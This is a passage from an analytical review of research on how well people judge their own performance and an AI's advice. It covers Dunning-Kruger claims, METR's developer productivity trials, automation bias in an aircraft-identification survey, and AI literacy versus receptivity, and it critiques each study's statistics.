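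The ideal weight also falls when a person and an AI draw on the same evidence. If a doctor and an AI both rely on one blood test, the AI's agreement adds little, and a doctor who treats it as a second opinion counts the test twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) proves that a weak AI can then make a person less accurate than she is alone. Some distrust protects her in such cases. This does not excuse the workers in Kong and colleagues' data, though, because they shared only an estimated 7% of GPT-4o's evidence and 13% of Llama's.

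People do sometimes follow an AI whose advice they should ignore. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which people discussed difficult two-option questions with a chatbot that always argued for the right answer or always for the wrong one. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, the always-right chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%.

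Anyone who expected the second chatbot to be right even occasionally trusted it too much. But students who answered the questions without help averaged only 47%, so someone who had no information about the chatbot's accuracy had little reason to prefer her own answer. Following the chatbot may have been reasonable given what she knew, even though her belief about it was badly wrong.

Studies that measure both trust and reliance do find that they rise together. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had lay people answer science questions and doctors make diagnoses, and rate their trust in the AI after each case. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. But they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. Reporting only the wrong diagnoses would make low trust look like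 good judgment.

### Do people who overrate themselves ignore good advice?

An earlier experiment, *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), tested whether the Dunning-Kruger effect leads people to rely on AI too little. The 249 online participants answered logic questions with four options each, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answers. They worked through two batches of six questions, and the AI was right on four in each batch. After each batch, they estimated how many of their final answers were right.

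He and colleagues then divided people by whether they had underestimated, correctly estimated or overestimated their score on the first batch.

| First batch | Underestimated | Correct | Overestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Took right advice after a wrong first answer | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| Kept a right first answer against wrong advice | 67% | 41% | 27% |

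The 101 people who overestimated their scores switched to the AI's answer much less often than the others. The three groups did not differ significantly in how much they said they trusted the AI. He et al. conclude that overestimating their own performance makes people rely on AI too little.

The grouping does not support that conclusion, because it uses the same six answers to measure both overestimation and reliance. Suppose two people each expect to get four questions right. One follows the AI every time, gets four and joins the accurate group. The other ignores the AI, gets two and joins the overestimators. They were equally confident, so the second person's low reliance made her look overconfident, not the other way around. Bad luck would also lower some people's scores and move them into the overestimating group.

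The last row of the table adds to this doubt. When given wrong advice, the overestimators kept their right answers least often, whereas they should have kept them most often if overconfidence had made people cling to their own answers. The difference from the accurate group was not statistically significant, however, and each person saw only two pieces of wrong advice. Sorting people by score would produce this pattern, since rejecting good advice and accepting bad advice both lower the score.

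He et al. also sorted people by accuracy alone. The bottom quarter switched to the AI's answer in 27% of disagreements, and the top quarter in 46%. This comparison has the same flaw, because the AI was right on two thirds of the questions and switching could itself move someone into the top quarter.

The second batch offers a partial check. Between the batches, half of the participants took a tutorial that showed them their mistakes and explained the right answers. Among them, those who had underestimated themselves fell from 73% accuracy to 55%, while those who had overestimated themselves rose from 46% to 51%. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial gave the first group an inflated view of themselves or made them reluctant to use the AI. Regression toward the mean would also bring the two groups' accuracy closer together. The participants who did not take the tutorial could show how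 much of the change regression explains, but He and colleagues left them out of this comparison.

Participants who had overestimated their performance in the first batch still switched less often in the second, in 36% of disagreements compared with 48% for those who had underestimated it. Using new questions removes the effect of luck in the first batch, but it doesn't show whether the overestimation or the reluctance to switch came first. People who habitually ignore AI will do so in both batches, and ignoring it in the first helped to make them overestimators. Participants were also judging answers they had reached with the AI's help, so a high estimate could reflect faith in the AI as easily as faith in themselves.

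The idea remains plausible. *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024) studied it in a controlled experiment that looked at ability and self-knowledge separately. According to the version in *Management Science*, AI helped people of low ability more, and among people of equal ability it helped those who judged their own ability accurately more. Those who knew their ability was low gained the most. The study estimates that AI would narrow the performance gap between people nearly twice as much if everyone judged their own ability correctly.

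In the yes-or-no example, suppose a novice is right 60% of the time but thinks she is right 85% of the time. If she correctly believes the AI is right 80% of the time, she will reject its advice and be right only 60% of the time. If she also overrates the AI and believes it is right 90% of the time, she will follow it and be right 80% of the time. Her choices depend only on which of them she thinks is more accurate, so a researcher who sees her follow the AI cannot tell whether she judges both correctly or overrates both. If she overrates both, a warning that corrects only her view of the AI will lower her accuracy from 80% to 60%.

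## How people judge their own work when AI helped

People who do a task with an AI's help can judge the result accurately only if they also judge the AI's part in it. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) tested how well people do this in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, using the 20 law school entrance questions that Jansen and colleagues had given to people working alone. In Study 1, 246 people in the United States answered the questions with ChatGPT (GPT-4o, a 2024 model) open beside them. They had to send it at least one message per question and could copy the question and its answer options with a button. After each answer they rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and at the end they guessed how many they had got right.

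On average, participants answered 13.0 questions correctly but estimated that they had answered 16.5 correctly. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65 over 100 runs, so participants would have done slightly better by copying all its answers. Their average confidence was 82 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong. Metacognitive sensitivity, or how well their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones, averaged 0.62 when measured as the area under the curve, not far above the chance level of 0.5.

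Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, made two claims that the data do not support as worded. In Aalto University's announcement of the results, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, he said that with AI the Dunning-Kruger effect "vanishes" and that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence".

### The same overestimate without AI

Fernandes and colleagues had no group working without AI in Study 1, so they compared their participants with Jansen and colleagues' much larger sample. In Study 2, they added an unaided group and promised everyone an extra £0.50 for guessing their score accurately.

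| Study 2 | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| People | 245 | 207 |
| Actual score (of 20) | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Guessed score | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Confidence in right answers | 86 | 78 |
| Confidence in wrong answers | 83 | 73 |
| Area under the curve | 0.62 | 0.61 |

AI raised people's scores by 3.6 questions and their guesses of those scores by 3.5, so on average they allowed for the AI's help almost exactly. People who used AI were badly overconfident, but no more so than people who did not.

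The confidence ratings show a similar pattern. If they are read as percentages, AI users were about 85% sure of their answers and right 67% of the time, while the others were about 75% sure and right 49% of the time. The gap between confidence and accuracy was smaller with AI. But the slider ran from "unsure" to "certain", so the ratings are not true percentages.

However, AI users were about ten points more confident in their wrong answers than non-users were. They made fewer mistakes, about 7 in 20 rather than 10, but those mistakes felt more like right answers, which matters for anyone who checks only the answers they doubt.

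*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research up to March 2026, calls the work of Fernandes and colleagues the most direct test of how AI affects self-assessment. It illustrates that work with a diagram in which AI widens the gap between people's actual and self-assessed performance. Comparing Study 1 with Jansen and colleagues' sample does suggest a wider gap. But the gap did not widen in Study 2, which is the better comparison because both of its groups came from the same recruitment and had the same reason to guess accurately.

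Study 2 also seems to contradict the Edinburgh puzzle study, but its 20 answers per person are too few to test this reliably. In the Edinburgh study, weak performers' confidence was much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. In Study 2, the correlation between people's scores and their area under the curve, which measures this separation, was 0.09 with AI and 0.01 without it. However, for someone with 13 right answers and 7 wrong ones, chance alone gives the area a standard deviation of about 0.13, and the observed standard deviation among AI users was 0.12. Nearly all the differences between individuals could therefore be noise, which would hide a real link with skill.

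### Did the Dunning-Kruger effect vanish?

Fernandes and colleagues divided the people in Study 1 into quarters by score, but so many people tied that the groups were very uneven. The table shows the results, with each group's actual percentile calculated from the group sizes.

| Group | People | Actual score | Guessed score | Actual percentile | Guessed percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 110 | 10.8 | 15.3 | 22 | 65 |
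| Second | 59 | 14 | 17.4 | 57 | 71 |
| Third | 55 | 15 | 17.4 | 80 | 72 |
| Highest | 22 | 16 | 17.7 | 96 | 71 |

The lowest group overestimated its score by 4.5 questions and the highest by 1.7, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Participants' estimates of their rank look even more like Kruger and Dunning's 1999 graph. The lowest group placed itself 43 percentile points too high and the highest group 25 points too low. A line through the two groups, plotting estimated rank against actual rank, has a slope of 0.08, the same as in their logic test.

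In Study 2, AI may have slightly weakened the pattern, but the difference is small enough that it could easily be chance. The correlations and spreads that Fernandes and colleagues report imply that, for each extra right answer, people's estimates of their own scores were 0.44 questions higher with AI and 0.29 higher without it. Overestimation therefore fell by 0.56 questions for each extra right answer with AI and by 0.71 without it.

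Fernandes and colleagues base their conclusion on a statistical model instead. In simplified form:

actual share right = Φ(θ)

guessed share right = Φ((θ + b) ÷ σ)

Here θ is a person's skill, and Φ is the standard normal curve, which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A θ of 0 gives 50% right answers, and a θ of 0.84 gives 80%. The other two numbers, b and σ, are the same for everyone in a group. A positive b represents shared optimism. A σ above 1 pulls everyone's guesses toward the middle, and Fernandes and colleagues interpret it as noise, or a lack of information about one's own skill. They count a pattern as a Dunning-Kruger effect only if b is above 0 and σ is above 1.

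The table gives their estimates, followed by the errors the formula then predicts for people whose skill would get them 6, 10 or 16 right answers.

| Group | b | σ | Error at 6 | Error at 10 | Error at 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with AI | 0.45 | 1.01 | +3.4 | +3.4 | +2.0 |
| Jansen and colleagues' sample, without AI | 0.23 | 1.78 | +2.7 | +1.0 | −1.5 |
| Study 2, with AI | 0.63 | 1.13 | +4.7 | +4.2 | +2.1 |
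| Study 2, without AI | 0.75 | 1.53 | +5.2 | +3.8 | +1.0 |

The effect "vanishes" in the sense that σ is close to 1 for AI users, with a 95% range of 0.84 to 1.19 in Study 1 and 0.93 to 1.36 in Study 2. But even when σ is exactly 1, optimism produces larger errors lower down the scale, because people near the top have little room to guess higher. In Study 2, the predicted error falls by 2.6 questions between a skill of 6 and a skill of 16 with AI, compared with 4.2 without it. By the usual definition, the Dunning-Kruger effect is smaller with AI but still present.

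The model also undermines the idea that AI makes people more optimistic. Fernandes and colleagues point out that b was about twice as high in Study 1 as in Jansen and colleagues' sample. But in Study 2, b was slightly lower with AI than without, and the two ranges overlapped heavily. The higher b in Study 1 probably came from differences between its sample and Jansen and colleagues'.

### Whose skill the score measures

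These scores measure little of the participants' own ability, which is a bigger problem for the headline. When Fernandes and colleagues asked how participants had used ChatGPT, 145 of the 246 described relying on it heavily, often by copying in the question and accepting the answer. About three quarters of the 11,944 messages were close copies of the questions. The 145 heavy users averaged 13.0, about what ChatGPT scored alone.

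Nobody in Study 1 got more than 16 right. If everyone had copied answers that were right 68% of the time, with random mistakes, about 20 people would have scored 17 or more. ChatGPT therefore probably missed the same few questions for nearly everyone, and few people corrected it.

The lowest-scoring group may include people who overruled ChatGPT's right answers, happened to get worse answers from it, or barely used it. A skilled logician and an unskilled one who both copied all of ChatGPT's answers would get about the same score. Sorting people by score can't show whether unskilled people overrate themselves more, since nobody knows which of them were unskilled. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that AI may have made people "equally skilled yet unaware of their performance" instead of removing the effect.

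Their questionnaire has something more useful to offer on novices and trust. After the task, people thought ChatGPT working alone would have got 17.7 questions right, about 4 more than it really did. That is overtrust, and it is about as large as their overestimate of their own assisted scores. But the lowest group put ChatGPT's score at 17.3 and the highest at 18.0, so low performers did not overrate the AI more than high performers did. (These averages are rough, because the answers are so spread out that some people must have given numbers above 20.)

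The same people thought they would have got 11.6 right without AI, about 2 more than the unaided groups in either comparison actually got. They seem to have overrated both themselves and ChatGPT. ChatGPT doesn't explain all of their overconfidence, because the people in Study 2 who never saw it overestimated their scores by just as much.

Koch argues that people judge themselves by the quality of what they produce, and that AI improves their work faster than their understanding. He calls the result metacognitive decoupling. Koch describes a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with nearly a thousand students. Those who practiced mathematics with a basic GPT-4 tutor did 48% better than a control group during practice, but 17% worse on a later test without the tutor. A student could have estimated her practice score accurately and still overestimated what she could do alone.

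Fernandes and colleagues measured a different error. They asked participants how many questions they had solved using the AI, so participants who counted answers that ChatGPT had supplied were following instructions. This would be self-deception only if they thought the score described their own ability. They evidently distinguished their score from their ability, since they guessed that they would get about five fewer answers right without AI.

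Koch also describes two experiments that could explain why AI's mistakes feel right. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers without helping them tell which were right. Li and colleagues found that people's confidence in their own judgments moved toward the confidence an AI expressed, and stayed there after the AI was gone. Both effects would raise confidence in all the answers, which fits the ratings in Study 2, and neither depends on the person being a novice.

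### Self-rated knowledge of AI

Welsch's other claim rests on a 31-item questionnaire in which people rated their own AI literacy, meaning their understanding of AI and ability to use it. The items cover technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical use. Self-rated technical understanding correlated with overestimation at 0.21 in Study 1 and 0.20 among the AI users in Study 2.

In both studies, people who rated their technical understanding higher overestimated their scores more. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the link is weak and accounts for only about 4% of the variation in overestimation. In Study 1, people one standard deviation above average in self-rated technical understanding overestimated their score by about 4.3 questions, and people one standard deviation below average by about 2.7. For critical appraisal and practical use, the correlations were between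 0.05 and 0.14, and only one of the four was statistically significant.

The questionnaire also has the same weakness as the self-ratings in the Dunning-Kruger debate. Suppose two people know equally little about how language models work, and both get 13 questions right. One generally thinks well of herself, so she rates her technical understanding highly and guesses that she got 18 right. The other is more modest, so she rates her understanding lower and guesses 15. A researcher would find that the more "AI-literate" of the two was more overconfident, although they know the same amount.

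Self-flattery would not have to be very strong to produce the published correlation. If it explained a fifth of the variation in each of self-rated understanding and overestimation, and nothing else connected them, their correlation would be 0.2. Fernandes and colleagues themselves warn that people who know little about AI may overestimate their knowledge.

Self-flattery doesn't easily explain why technical understanding was more closely linked to overestimation than practical use was. If people simply exaggerated everything, the two links should have been about equally strong. People may find it easier to exaggerate knowledge they have never had to demonstrate, such as how a model learns, than a skill they use every week. Knowing some technical facts about AI may also really make people slightly too confident in it. Telling these explanations apart requires testing people's knowledge of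 AI rather than asking them to rate it.

In Study 2, people who claimed more technical understanding were also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with a correlation of −0.21. In Study 1 the correlation was −0.10, which could be chance. The rating scale may again explain the pattern, because these people gave higher confidence ratings overall, and ratings near the top of the slider have little room to differ.

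"Higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence" overstates the result, because the study measured how much people said they knew about AI and cannot show that this caused their overconfidence. Live Science described the most overconfident participants as the most experienced AI users, but participants rated what they knew and could do, not how long they had used AI.

### Developers who thought AI saved them time

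Experienced people can also misjudge how much AI helps with work they know well. In early 2025, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each task.

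Across 246 tasks, AI made the work take 19% longer. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. At these rates, a task that takes an hour without AI would take about 71 minutes with it, and the developers would think it had taken 48.

These developers were skeptical of the AI's code. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They still overrated its usefulness, so checking an AI's work carefully does not protect people from misjudging how much it helps them. Some of the time they lost went into checking.

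The developers were also not bad at estimating time in general. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. But they misjudged how AI changed their speed, which is hard to learn from experience because nobody does the same task both with and without AI. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have taken this to mean that they were working faster.

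Becker and colleagues also asked outside experts to predict the result. The 54 experts in machine learning predicted that AI would cut the time by 38%, and the 34 experts in economics predicted 39%. The machine learning experts were therefore neither noticeably more accurate nor much more optimistic than the economists. AI slowed down developers who had already used Cursor, the AI code editor in the trial, about as much as it slowed down the others.

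The trial is strong evidence that expertise in a task does not guarantee good judgment about how much AI helps with it. But it included only 16 developers and no beginners, who might have misjudged AI's help by less or by more. Its measure of AI's effect on speed is also out of date. METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and newer tools, and Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that AI probably now saved developers more time than it had in early 2025.

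METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, it estimated a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid doing them without AI, and other developers declined to take part at all.

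This changes how to use the first trial's result. A developer who believed in early 2025 that AI saved her 20% of her time was probably wrong. If she still believed this at the end of the year, she may have been right, even if she had become no better at judging AI.

Outdated beliefs can also lead people to underrate AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which people had eight hours to make a program run faster, using one of two AI models. Those with the newer model, Claude Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Someone who judged the newer model by an accurate estimate of the older one would have underrated it.

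Surveys can't show whether people's beliefs about AI now match its actual effect on their work. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the typical respondent thought AI made their work three times as fast. Median estimates of how much it increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Respondents with more experience of AI tools reported larger gains in value. They may have overrated AI more, but they may also have been better at using it or have kept using it because it suited their work.

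METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. METR leans toward thinking that they lowered their estimates because they knew about the 2025 trial, although they may have overcorrected, or AI may help less with their work. If METR is right, they were less optimistic because they knew that people overestimate AI's help, not because they knew how AI works.

### When the AI is almost always right

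Fernandes and colleagues' results come from a model that got about a third of the questions wrong. Repeating the original experiment with a much better model would not be very informative, because near-perfect answers leave almost no overconfidence to measure. Koch calls for similar studies of coding, writing, medical reasoning and decisions at work.

Suppose an AI gets each of the 20 questions right 98% of the time, its mistakes fall at random, and everyone copies its answers. The average score would be 19.6, so even if every participant guessed 20, the average overestimate would be only 0.4 questions. The overestimate in Study 2 was nearly ten times that. A researcher might conclude that better AI had corrected people's overconfidence, when people trusted the AI as much as before and only its accuracy had improved.

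A small Dunning-Kruger pattern would still appear. About two thirds of the participants would get all 20 questions right, and the rest would average 18.8. If everyone knew exactly how good the AI was and expected 19.6, the people with perfect scores would seem to underestimate themselves by 0.4 questions and the others to overestimate themselves by 0.8. This could happen even if all the participants were equally skilled and the two groups differed only in the AI's luck.

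Confidence in single answers would be even harder to study. Two thirds of the participants would get every answer right, so a researcher couldn't calculate how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Each participant would have to answer 500 questions to make ten mistakes on average.

Researchers can get around this by choosing questions that the AI gets wrong, as Marcoccia and colleagues did. But people who know that the AI is right 98% of the time have good reason to be confident in its answer to a question they cannot judge themselves. They would look very overconfident on questions chosen to make it fail.

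## Knowledge of AI and the readiness to follow its advice

AI novices might trust AI too much because they don't know how it goes wrong. Another theory is that people who know a little about AI are more at risk of trusting it too much than people who know nothing. It draws on research into the "beginner's bubble", the surge of overconfidence that follows a little learning. In *Overconfidence among beginners*, Sanchez and Dunning (2018) had people learn tasks such as diagnosing "zombie diseases" from physical symptoms. After only a few cases, people formed theories about how to do the task. Many of these theories were wrong, and Sanchez and Dunning attributed the bubble to them. Later cases conflicted with the theories, and confidence leveled off for a while as accuracy slowly improved, but then confidence began to rise again.

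The bubble concerns people's confidence in their own judgment. Applying it to trust in AI assumes that someone who overrates her understanding of AI will also overrate the AI. But she might be too sure that she can spot its mistakes, or wrongly believe that it is useless.

### An experiment with aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested the idea in a 2022 survey of about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Respondents decided whether military aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit and partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomized whether the recommendation was right and whether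 they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

They also scored each respondent's AI background from 0 to 1. Two fifths of the score was familiarity, meaning how much the person had heard or learned about AI. Another two fifths was experience in programming and in using applications that the person believed contained AI. The last fifth was knowledge, measured by two quiz questions so hard that only 25 of 9,016 people got both completely right. One asked what types of AI there are, and the intended answer was presumably "supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning". Those are types of machine learning, so an expert could reasonably have picked "none of the above". The score mostly measures exposure to AI, and the survey provides little evidence about people who understand AI well.

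Horowitz and Kahn's statistical model predicts that people with the lowest possible score would switch answers after 20% of the AI's recommendations, with the rate peaking at 25% for middle scorers and falling to 16% at the highest score. They describe the lowest scorers as averse to algorithms, middle scorers as prone to automation bias (relying on a machine more than its reliability justifies), and the highest scorers as relying on AI about the right amount. But by these figures, the lowest scorers switched more often than the highest scorers, which doesn't fit the description of them as averse.

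### What a switch shows

Horowitz and Kahn counted every changed answer as a switch, whether it corrected a mistake or introduced one. They also included rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer, whereas *Beyond AI advice* (2026), for example, counts only disagreements and separates right advice from wrong. If the AI disagreed half the time and people switched only then, the peak switch rate of 25% would mean they followed it in half of their disagreements.

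Whether that is too often depends on how often the AI was right. Of the nine versions of each round, four gave right advice, four gave wrong advice and one gave none. The published shares suggest that these versions were about equally common, so the AI's advice was right about half the time. Anyone who could identify aircraft correctly more often than that would have done best by ignoring it. But respondents couldn't have known this, because Horowitz and Kahn told them only how much testing the AI had undergone. The switching rates therefore don't show who relied on the AI more than was reasonable.

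An appendix to the paper does separate good switches from bad ones. Among people who had done poorly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. This is better evidence that knowing about AI helps people judge its advice, because switching at random would have given about 50%. But few people scored high on AI background, so the figure of nearly 70% may depend on a small group.

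Horowitz and Kahn also found that people who got no practice rounds right switched after just over 25% of the AI's recommendations, compared with 18% for people who got all five right. They treat the practice score as a measure of self-confidence, but it is a poor measure of skill. The average was 2.65 out of 5, and guessing would give 2.5. If everyone had had the same 53% chance of identifying each aircraft, luck alone would have given the scores a standard deviation of 1.12, close to the actual 1.21. The feedback therefore mostly reflected luck, but people seem to have acted on it anyway. This supports the idea that people who doubt themselves follow AI more, although the pattern could also come from careless respondents, who would tend to score badly and switch at random.

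### Whether the curve comes down

The evidence for a rise and fall comes from an equation with a squared term. In simplified form, where B is the score for AI background:

log-odds of switching = constant + 1.289B − 1.547B²

The curve peaks at B = 1.289 ÷ (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. The table shows the switching rates that the equation gives at several scores, starting from the published 20% at zero.

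| AI background | Position among respondents | Predicted switching rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lowest score | 20% |
| 0.20 | Median | 23% |
| 0.31 | Three quarters score lower | 24% |
| 0.42 | Peak of the curve | 25% |
| 0.53 | Two standard deviations above average | 24% |
| 0.86 | Highest score in the summary table | 19% |
| 1 | Highest possible score, which nobody reached | 16% |

More than three quarters of respondents are on the rising part of the curve, where the equation predicts that people with more AI background follow the AI slightly more. The fall is barely visible until scores that very few respondents reached, and the 16% figure doesn't apply to anyone in the survey.

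A squared term also tends to produce a fall even when there is none, because a parabola fitted to a rise and then a plateau cannot level off and must eventually come down. Suppose switching rises from 20% at a score of 0 to 24% at a score of 0.3, then stays at 24% at all higher scores. A parabola through the true rates at 0, 0.3 and 0.5 peaks at 0.4, returns to 20% at 0.8 and drops to about 15% at 1. That is close to the published curve, although reliance never falls in this example.

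In *Bending Over Backwards*, Simonsohn (2025) found this problem in a study of AI and creativity. The study had reported that workers are most creative when they use AI a moderate amount. Its 188 workers rated their own AI use from 1 to 7, and their supervisors rated their creativity. But 38% of the workers rated their use between 1 and 2, and fewer than 10% between 6 and 7. The steep rise at the low end had bent the fitted curve downward at the high end. When Simonsohn removed the lowest AI-use scores, the downturn disappeared, even though all the heavy AI users were still in the data.

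He recommends a different test, which he introduced in *Two-lines* (Simonsohn, 2017). It fits one straight line to the lower scores and another to the higher scores. The test counts a rise and fall as real only if the first line slopes up, the second slopes down and both slopes are statistically significant. The two lines do not have to meet, because each is used only to estimate the average slope in its range. The result depends on where the data are divided, and dividing at the parabola's peak was the least effective of the methods Simonsohn compared. His procedure instead chooses a point that strengthens the weaker line at the expense of the stronger one. In the creativity study, the test gave a p-value of 0.81, so there was no good evidence of a downturn.

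The aircraft survey is large enough for such a test, since about 2,250 people scored above 0.31 and each received AI advice in about four rounds, giving some 10,000 decisions. Horowitz and Kahn report that the unadjusted switching rate peaks near the average score, declines and then levels out above 0.31. This decline may well be real, but the raw rates combine nine countries, which may differ in both AI background and willingness to switch, and Horowitz and Kahn report no test of whether the decline could be due to chance. The survey moderately supports the claim that people with the least exposure to AI follow it less than people with some exposure, and weakly supports the claim that reliance falls again among the well informed.

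### Cadets and the public

In a follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Military Academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The study does not replicate the curve, because it compares two groups and reuses the public's answers from 2022.

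| Measure | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Average AI background | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Switched answers, according to the summary tables | 23% | 14% |
| Switched answers, according to the text | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier AI rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| "Rejected" right AI advice, as a share of easier AI rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

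The paper gives two sets of switching rates, one about twice the other, and does not explain the difference. If the lower rates count only changes toward the advice, about half of all changes were away from answers the advice supported, which would suggest that many answers were careless. In both sets, the public switched considerably more often than the cadets.

For the last two rows, Kahn and colleagues used only the easier rounds, in which respondents could check the advice against a guide to the aircraft's features. The 9.0% and 3.9% look small partly because they are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. For only the rounds with wrong AI advice, the model's estimates are 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets. These figures still include people who had no right answer to abandon because their first answer was wrong. If first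 answers were right as often as in practice, the public abandoned a right answer for a wrong one about 35% of the time when they could have, and the cadets about 11%.

The last row doesn't support Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that cadets were just as reluctant as the public to take good advice. Advice was right in only about half of the rounds, so 45% of all rounds is roughly 90% of the rounds with right advice. A figure this high makes sense only if "rejecting" right advice includes keeping a first answer that already agreed with it. Suppose that in both groups, 90 out of 100 people given right advice keep their first answer. If 77% of the cadets' first answers are right, 23 cadets need correcting, and 10 of them accept the correction. Among the public, 48 need correcting, and again 10 accept it. The two groups could therefore have identical rejection rates but differ greatly in how well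 they use good advice.

The cadets followed less wrong advice, but it is much less clear that this was because they knew more about AI. They were also better at identifying aircraft, so they had more reason to keep their own answers and were better able to check the AI's. The difference between the groups remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores. But each score came from only five rounds, so luck probably explains most of the variation in scores, and the adjustment removes only part of the difference in skill.

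In the same analysis, AI background did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice. The cadets' average score of 0.41 is also hard to reconcile with the earlier curve, which peaks at 0.42. If that curve applied to the cadets, they should have been among the most willing to switch. Kahn and colleagues instead describe them as further along the curve toward accurate judgment. However, the researchers had changed how they weighted the index, so the two scores are not strictly comparable.

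The groups differed in other ways. The cadets were all at one American academy and 72% were men, while the public came from nine countries and 43% were men. Cadets earned a little course credit for taking part, and fewer than half of those invited did. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task had not changed. They also argue that even if people knew more about AI by 2025, the average person would still be at an early stage "from a Dunning-Kruger perspective", but this assumes the Dunning-Kruger curve, which is in question.

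Two other findings suggest that the cadets thought more carefully about the advice. They switched almost twice as often when its source was described as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%), while the public switched about equally often under either description (11.7% against 11.4%). The cadets were also less convinced that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans. Slightly more of them disagreed than agreed, whereas among the public those who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points. Military training, familiarity with newer AI or taking the survey more seriously could each explain these differences.

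### Wanting to use AI without understanding it

Research on consumers seems to show the opposite of what the aircraft survey found. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) report seven studies in which people who knew less about AI were generally more willing to use it. This surprised most people they asked, and all 36 executives they surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

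In six of the studies, Tully and colleagues tested people's knowledge with 17 or 25 multiple-choice questions instead of asking them to rate it themselves. Their measures of receptivity included how often people used AI tools, whether students would use a chatbot for assignments, and whether people would prefer an AI or a human to do a task. The published statistics for the second to sixth studies imply correlations between knowledge and receptivity ranging from −0.07 to −0.32.

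Tully and colleagues propose that people who understand AI less are more receptive to it because it seems magical to them. When a program writes a funny story, someone who knows little about AI may feel awe, while someone who knows more sees pattern matching. In a survey of 1,006 Americans, people who knew less about AI agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", and this partly accounted for their greater receptivity.

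Yet in another of the studies, with 1,000 participants, people with less knowledge of AI rated it as less capable of tasks such as composing a song or driving a car, and were more afraid of its effect on humanity. People can be eager to try something mysterious and a little frightening without believing that it is reliable. These ratings do not measure overtrust directly, since they concern what AI can do and not how often it errs, but they are evidence against the idea that ignorance of AI leads people to overrate it.

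The link also depends on the task. Tully and colleagues found that people who knew less about AI were more willing to leave it tasks that seemed to need distinctly human qualities, such as a sense of humor, while people who knew more were more willing to leave it tasks that seemed to need only abilities humans and machines share, such as calculation. Identifying an aircraft from the shape of its wings and tail is probably a task of the second kind. If so, these results suggest that the people who know least about AI would follow it less in the aircraft task, as Horowitz and Kahn found at the low end of their index.

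*AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) reanalyzed the study of past AI use, in which 401 people said how often they had used five kinds of AI tool in the previous six months. The reanalysis reproduced the overall result but found that it came mostly from four less common kinds of tool: image generators, productivity tools, website design services and health apps. For each additional standard deviation of AI knowledge, the odds of having used such a tool at all were 32% lower. The odds for writing assistants such as ChatGPT were only 6% lower, a difference that could easily be chance. With Tully and colleagues' control variables, the link for writing assistants was stronger and statistically significant in some models, so Inouzhe Valdes does not conclude that it is zero.

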